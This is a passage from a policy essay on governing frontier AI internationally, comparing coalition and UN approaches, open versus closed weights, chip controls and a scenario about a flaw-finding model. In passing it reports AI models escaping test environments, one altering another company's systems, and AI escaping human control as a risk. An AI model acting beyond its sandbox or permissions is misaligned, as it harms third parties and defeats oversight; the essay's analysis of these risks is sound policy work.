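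Progress was slower than that. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to his counterparts about creating a safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and produced a chair's statement on frontier AI safety that included a high-level expert group as one option, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026).

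Mensch also warned that American companies could make themselves "unassailable" abroad by owning the standards and enforcing them. Mistral competes with those companies, so he has a commercial reason to object. But a country that already depends on American models would become more dependent if American companies also wrote the tests that every model had to pass.

### Can a club of democracies govern a global risk?

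The day after the order, Jordan Ryan, who has written extensively on reforming the United Nations, published *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a broader criticism of Amodei's plan. Ryan agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he objects to the international half of the plan.

Ryan starts from the risks Amodei himself describes. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, and an AI system that escaped human control wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders. He concludes that a safety system has to work outside the coalition as well. It needs a way to verify what developers are doing wherever the danger is, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust. It also needs legitimacy, since governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. A coalition that shuts out much of the world will find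 both difficult to achieve.

Ryan notes that Amodei often compares AI with nuclear weapons but leaves out how governments dealt with those weapons. Governments formed alliances, but they also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which covered rivals as well as allies. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. Under his proposal, the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would be central to setting the standards, and the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems would rest with a body that has wider legitimacy than any single coalition.

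The history of biological weapons is less encouraging, as Ryan acknowledges. Countries spent about a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. It also shows the weakness of a process that includes nearly every country, because one powerful country can undo years of work. Excluding authoritarian states wouldn't have saved the talks, since the United States is a democracy and would lead Amodei's coalition.

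Supporters of a coalition can reply that a small group can start sooner and admit others later, as Amodei proposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew this way. France and China, both nuclear powers, didn't join until 1992, more than two decades after it took effect. But the Soviet Union, America's main rival at the time, was a member from the beginning, so the treaty isn't a precedent for starting without China, the main rival today.

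The claim that democracies can move faster needs better evidence than the G7's record. Its seven governments broadly trust one another, but they couldn't agree on a text about access in June and had only a chair's statement four months later.

Ryan's two requirements, verification and legitimacy, call for different sets of members. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel mentioned earlier. Inspectors with access to data centres in those two countries would therefore see most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model, though not who was misusing an open-weight model on rented servers elsewhere. Checking for dangerous training runs mainly requires China's participation, while legitimacy requires many more countries, including those with no large data centres.

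Those countries may want something different from what Ryan expects. Stanford FSI's memo says that debates about AI in many middle powers and developing countries focus on dependence, concentrated markets and jobs. People there often see catastrophic risks as remote. A UN process that offered verification without access to AI might therefore struggle to win the support of the governments it needs. China has noticed this demand. On the last day of the Évian summit, its top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the AI cooperation organisation China was setting up, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*.

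### What a middle power can do

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to Évian that the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). A middle power has three main ways to get advanced AI, and the second has a Chinese and an American version.

| Option | Main cost | What the country keeps in a dispute | What others can still withhold |
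|---|---|---|---|
| Buy hosted access | Fees for use | Its own data and any fallback system | The model, immediately |
| Run Chinese open weights | Hardware, engineers and safety work | Every copy it has downloaded | Updates and later models from China; chips from the United States and its allies |
| Run American open weights | The same, for a model further behind the frontier | Every copy it has downloaded | Updates, later models and chips |
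| Build models with other countries | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars, and years of work | The weights, the data and the engineers | New chips |

#### Hosted access with a promise

Hosted access is the easiest way for a country to get the strongest models, but it is also the easiest form of access to lose. A Stanford FSI memo considers whether Washington could formalize the trusted-partner idea by promising "assured access" in return for commitments on safety and security. It finds that many countries don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Such a promise would be worth most to a country that could retaliate if Washington broke it.

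Some countries could bargain with the United States, which, according to the memo, wants India's data and Brazil's energy. But a government may be able to use such leverage only once, because American companies would then look for other suppliers. A small country without scarce minerals or a large market would have little to bargain with.

A dependent country would have to rely on Macron's argument that cutting off customers is bad for business. Fable's quick return gives that argument some support. But Washington restored Mythos to American organisations first, and Anthropic had to make concessions to the government before foreigners got anything back. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the allies' complaints mattered.

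#### Open weights

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. Downloaded copies would keep working if China issued its own version of the June order, so a hospital running Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on China mainly for later models and corrections.

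When someone finds a new way to hijack an AI agent, the hospital has to get an updated model from the developer or retrain its own. The centre reports that Europe has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies for advanced AI engineers. Open weights also come without the monitoring, security tools and legal compliance systems that a hosted provider supplies, so the hospital has to build these or combine products from several companies.

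The EU also has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, by the centre's estimate. A European hospital that ran Kimi on Nvidia chips would depend on Chinese developers for its next model and on American export policy for its next chips. This is safer than depending on a single government for both, since neither could stop the existing system by itself, but it exposes the hospital to the decisions of two governments.

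American open weights avoid reliance on China, but the best of them are further behind the frontier than Kimi is. Europe's Mistral publishes some of its models, but the centre says they lag six to 12 months behind leading American and Chinese systems and cost more per token. It recommends using public purchasing to support several European developers instead of one, while still allowing governments to buy closed models where those are clearly better. It also wants Europe to spend more on defences against misuse, because attackers can use open models whichever models European hospitals choose.

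#### Pooling money

A small country can build its own model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, but keeping up with the most advanced models takes far more money. In June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The Canadian developer Cohere had already bought Germany's Aleph Alpha.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty" for Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets, while each country kept control over how it used the results. The aim is for them to keep buying a great deal from the United States, but with enough capacity and choice that no single supplier could force a country to obey.

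Brookings advises against building another general-purpose chatbot, because near-frontier Chinese model weights are so cheap that few customers would pay for an alternative. It recommends concentrating on AI for physical systems such as hospitals, power grids and railways. China is strong there too, and accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. But a railway or hospital may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is, which gives a trusted supplier a market.

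The full plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. In July the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

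Brookings therefore puts much of its hope in government purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the July offer. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. But much of the €2 trillion goes on things AI companies don't sell, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. The example of Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud, is also discouraging. It spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American companies.

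Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, has 44 investors. It plans to produce its first major model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. Its data centre will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this project will depend on American export policy. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and keeping open-weight models in reserve, but accepts that none of these measures would close the gap in computing power.

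Washington might also resist. Brookings notes that the "duplicative initiatives" in the draft American letter about Pax Silica could include a project run entirely by allies. Stanford FSI says Washington might offer countries separate deals to break up any such group. The allies have some leverage, because American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. Brookings advises them not to use it as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The EU took much the same approach in June, when Politico reported that it avoided making a fuss about the shutdown and asked for closer cooperation.

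#### Choosing by task

A country can use different options for different tasks. Stanford FSI's memo says that the success of national plans may depend on working out which tasks need a frontier model and which need only a "good enough" one, and that many governments haven't done this.

For the health service, summarising records and drafting letters probably belong in the second group, and it could do both with an open-weight model on its own machines. But to search its software for security flaws, it would want hosted access to something like Mythos, because attackers may have a better model than the open-weight one. Another order like the one in June would then interrupt that search, but doctors could still use the system that handles their patients' records.

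## Can a coalition lead and still open access?

A health service can combine the two strategies on a small scale by running an open-weight model for patient records and renting a frontier model for security work. Governments could combine them by competing with China through open weights, publishing only models that fall below a danger threshold, restricting chips while sharing models, or sharing safety work while keeping weights closed.

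### Competing through open weights

The Trump administration put both strategies into one document in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promised to enforce chip export controls more strictly and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also called for "leading open models founded on American values", because such models could become global standards in parts of business and research. But Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

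Officials proposed modest practical help: a market where start-ups and academics could buy computing time more flexibly, more shared computing for researchers, and efforts to get small businesses using open models. They left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, a commentary on the plan, complains that the plan made nobody responsible for producing the leading models it called for. That criticism has held up well. Sixteen months later, Raschka's ranking put the best American open-weight model 84 days behind the best Chinese one.

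Hedlin proposes a stronger incentive. Washington would set performance and safety criteria and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. This should reassure investors, who are wary of a business that gives away its main product. Government agencies that need to customise a model would favour American open-weight ones. Closed developers could sell "distillation rights", which would let open-weight companies legally train on the closed models' answers. Hedlin also expects strong American open-weight models to help in diplomacy, because without them Beijing could dismiss any limits Washington proposed on open-weight models as an attack on Chinese industry.

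The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for regular releases of open models. American companies publish models irregularly, so users such as hospitals can't plan their upgrades around the next one. The companies also want protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, any laboratory that used this protection, known as a safe harbour, would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had passed them.

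How much Congress should ask in return for antitrust protection depends on why the companies want it. According to an article in Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact colleagues at other companies about security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for protection a ruse. If they are right, Congress would be permitting collusion, and a few published models might be too little to ask in return. A laboratory that didn't want the protection could still keep everything closed.

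Open weights appeal to countries without frontier developers. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, as its acting digital minister explains in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). The institute estimated in February that Chinese models accounted for 50–60% of new open-model adoption and American models for 25–30%.

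The weakest point of all these plans is that the American model must be good enough to win users from Kimi and still safe to publish. Moonshot's filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its new hacking ability, partly because programming and hacking skills overlap. Washington could pay for a dangerous model, or for a safe one that few programmers want. Distillation rights have a similar problem, since a Chinese laboratory could download the resulting model and get some of the closed model's abilities without opening fraudulent accounts.

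### Publishing models below a danger threshold

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which government safety institutes would set the danger threshold above which developers restrict a model. In the United States, President Trump ordered a system of reviews in June 2026, and the director of the National Security Agency, rather than a safety institute, decides which models it covers. Companies accepted the voluntary system in August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish the thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" with early access. That secrecy would be awkward for a coalition, because an allied health service, for example, couldn't tell which models the United States might hold back.

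The August system also exempts open models, which nobody can recall once their weights are published. Its 30-day government review covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had earlier recommended almost the reverse, with criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

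Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* uses Meta to argue that exempting these models makes little sense. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would put it outside the review. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that such incidents call for more accountability from the developers who control closed systems, and that reviewing every downloadable model would turn Washington into a "national software-release office". But the developer of an open-weight model loses almost all of that control on release, so a review beforehand is more valuable for an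 open model than for a closed one.

A published threshold would at least be predictable. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is well above the training threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although the two models are almost equally capable. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

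The American company Thinking Machines leaves more to the developer's judgement. It publishes open-weight models and sells a hosted service for customising models, so it has a stake in this debate. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends widening access in stages and choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each one. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests. These turned out to be no more dangerous than open-weight models already available. The company admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

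If the threshold depends on comparing a new model with those already available to download, the least cautious of the strong developers sets it for everyone, and that developer may be a rival. American rules can't prevent this. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since they threaten it too.

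### Restricting chips and sharing models

Amodei's July statement also comes close to a policy of controlling hardware while leaving most models unrestricted. He repeats his calls for chip controls and action against distillation, but describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". The Action Plan is more open because it pairs chip controls with open weights and lets developers decide what is safe to publish. A fuller version of this policy would have developers publish strong models with detailed documentation.

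The argument for this combination is that a rival that has a model's weights can run only as many copies as its chips allow. A hospital needs only a few copies, so a chip shortage would affect it much less than it would affect a government trying to read every citizen's messages. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security argues instead that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed while developers on every continent adapt and improve open models.

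The main weakness is that publication gives away much of what the extra chips made possible. Most of a training effort can go on exploratory work, and a rival with a strong model and a full description of how its developer built it could skip much of that work. The rival could also run the published model on its own machines and train its next model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and it would have no account for anyone to ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October, such as stopping users from editing the history of a conversation, but these don't work for a model whose weights are public.

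The controls would also have to exempt countries that are neither members nor adversaries. Otherwise a hospital in a non-aligned country could have an American model but no American chips to run it on, and might turn to Huawei instead. The Tony Blair Institute notes that Huawei already markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in countries such as South Africa.

### Sharing safety work and keeping weights closed

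A coalition could instead keep the weights of its strongest models private and share safety methods, test results and incident reports with everyone, including China. Bostrom and Hedlin each support part of this idea. Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques in 2017. Hedlin, who also wants open weights, compares giving China safer methods for open models to the US sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The incident hotline that Trump and Xi agreed on could carry the most urgent reports.

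The nuclear comparison has a limit. A better lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger, but a method that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. The usual example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop this so that models would do what people wanted, and it also helped turn language models into successful products. How serious the problem is depends on what developers share:

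- An incident report usually gives away little. If OpenAI explains how its agents got out of a test environment, another laboratory can build a stronger one, but it doesn't learn how to build better agents. Details of a new jailbreak should wait until developers have had time to respond.
- Test scores can make a race more dangerous by showing a rival where it stands, but developers already publish most of them.
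- Test questions can become training exercises. Thinking Machines complains that developers often treat results in simulated cyberattacks as just another score to improve. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the method and keeping the tasks private, as CAISI does with some of its tests.
- Filtering methods can work in reverse. Moonshot traced Kimi's hacking ability to particular kinds of training material, and a military laboratory could use the same information to decide what to add.

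American companies find it hard to share even with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests the companies may have feared attention from regulators.

Some leakage of capability seems acceptable if it means fewer accidents, especially if developers withhold test questions and training recipes. The bigger weakness is that other countries get little. A hospital there would know more about which models to avoid but would have no model it could run. Outsiders would also have to trust most of a developer's results because they couldn't examine the weights.

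### The four combinations compared

Nobody has measured these policies side by side, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence about time lags, safeguards and patching. They compare each policy with keeping the strongest models closed and sharing little about them.

| Effect on | Compete through open weights | Publish below a threshold | Restrict chips, share models | Share safety work only |
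|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's capability | Little gain while American open models trail Kimi; more if they overtake it | Small gain, if the threshold is in the right place | Large gain in quality, but chips limit how many copies it can run | Small gain, because some safety methods also improve models |
| Casual misuse | Rises if the model beats existing downloads, since users can remove refusals | Stays limited until a rival publishes something stronger | Rises, because criminals need far fewer chips than armies | Hardly changes, if jailbreak details wait for a fix |
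| Defenders | Get private tools, but no head start on attackers | Can get a head start on the strongest models and their own copies of weaker ones | Get private copies of strong models, but no head start | Get better warnings, but still need hosted access |
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can test the weights, but the training data may stay secret | Good below the threshold; by invitation above it | Best, because documentation comes with the weights | Outsiders can read the results but can't check most of them |
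| Countries without frontier developers | Get an alternative to Chinese models, but still need chips | Can keep weaker models; need permission for the strongest | Can keep strong models, if they can buy hardware | Get knowledge, but no model |
| Reversibility | Governments can end the payments, but nobody can recall the weights | Developers can open more later, but can't withdraw what they have published | Governments can change chip rules, but nobody can recall the weights | Developers can still open or restrict the models; published methods stay public |

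A government could combine parts of several columns by restricting chips, exchanging incident reports with Beijing and funding open-weight models below a threshold. The hard cases are models near the threshold, where the right choice depends on what a rival is about to publish.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer in the coalition has a model that finds and exploits software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer expects a Chinese laboratory to publish an equivalent model in six months. Hospitals across the coalition use software with flaws that either model could find.

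Hosted access is the most urgent choice. At the rates Landolt and colleagues used, a software maker needs roughly 19 weeks after getting access before users have installed a patch.

| When the software maker gets access | When users have the patch | Compared with the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Week 19 | 7 weeks before |
| After 8 weeks, like the 150 organisations Anthropic added in June | Week 27 | 1 week after |
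| After 13 weeks, about as long as ENISA took from invitation to testing | Week 32 | 6 weeks after |

These averages come from simulated experts, and many real patches would take longer. Six months may also be optimistic. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 148 days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5, and it did about as well in British hacking tests. The developer should therefore give access to the makers of widely used software at once, and to hospitals' suppliers within weeks. It should also pay people to check reports and write patches.

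Chip controls can do little in that time. The rival probably has most of the hardware it needs to finish its model, so tighter controls would mainly limit how many attacks the Chinese state could run at once. The coalition's own data centres are more useful, since governments could give volunteer software projects free computing time on them to scan their code.

The weights should stay closed for now. If the developer published them, hospitals with enough hardware would get a private security tool, but criminals would get the same tool before most patches existed. The developer could let allied governments download the weights if they could protect the file. It should also keep private the training code and the exercises that taught the model to attack, because both could help the rival finish sooner.

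Documentation can be more open from the start, including to China. The developer can publish its safety results and incident reports immediately, then describe each flaw once users have had time to patch it.

When the rival publishes its model's weights, government testers should try both models on the same attacks before anyone decides whether to publish the coalition's model. A general index isn't enough, since Kimi K3 ranked near the top of one but did poorly on the Chrome flaws. If the two models do equally well, publishing the coalition's adds little to what attackers can do and gives hospitals an alternative to the Chinese one. If the rival's model is much weaker, the coalition's should stay closed.

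Other facts would also change the answer:

| If it turns out that | The better choice is |
|---|---|
| The rival will publish in six weeks | Admit every serious defender now and start with software that attackers can reach over the internet, since most patches won't arrive in time |
| A hostile agency has already stolen the weights | Warn software makers and widen hosted access quickly; secrecy now protects only against less skilled attackers |
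| The rival decides to keep its model closed | Keep the weights closed after month six too, because publishing would give criminals something new |
| Software projects can't write patches fast enough | Spend more on maintainers; extra months of secrecy would achieve little without them |
| Washington is likely to cut off allies again | Arrange gated downloads early and accept a higher risk of theft |
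| The model can also help design dangerous viruses | Keep the weights closed, even if the rival publishes |

The answer is different for biological viruses because a six-month head start helps only if defenders can fix the problem in that time. Anthropic's July statement accepts many of the benefits claimed in the open letter that Microsoft posted, but Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He expects defences against a pandemic-level virus to take years even in the best case. Even if a rival had already released its model, releasing the coalition's could still do harm, since it might be easier to use or better at a step where the rival's fails.
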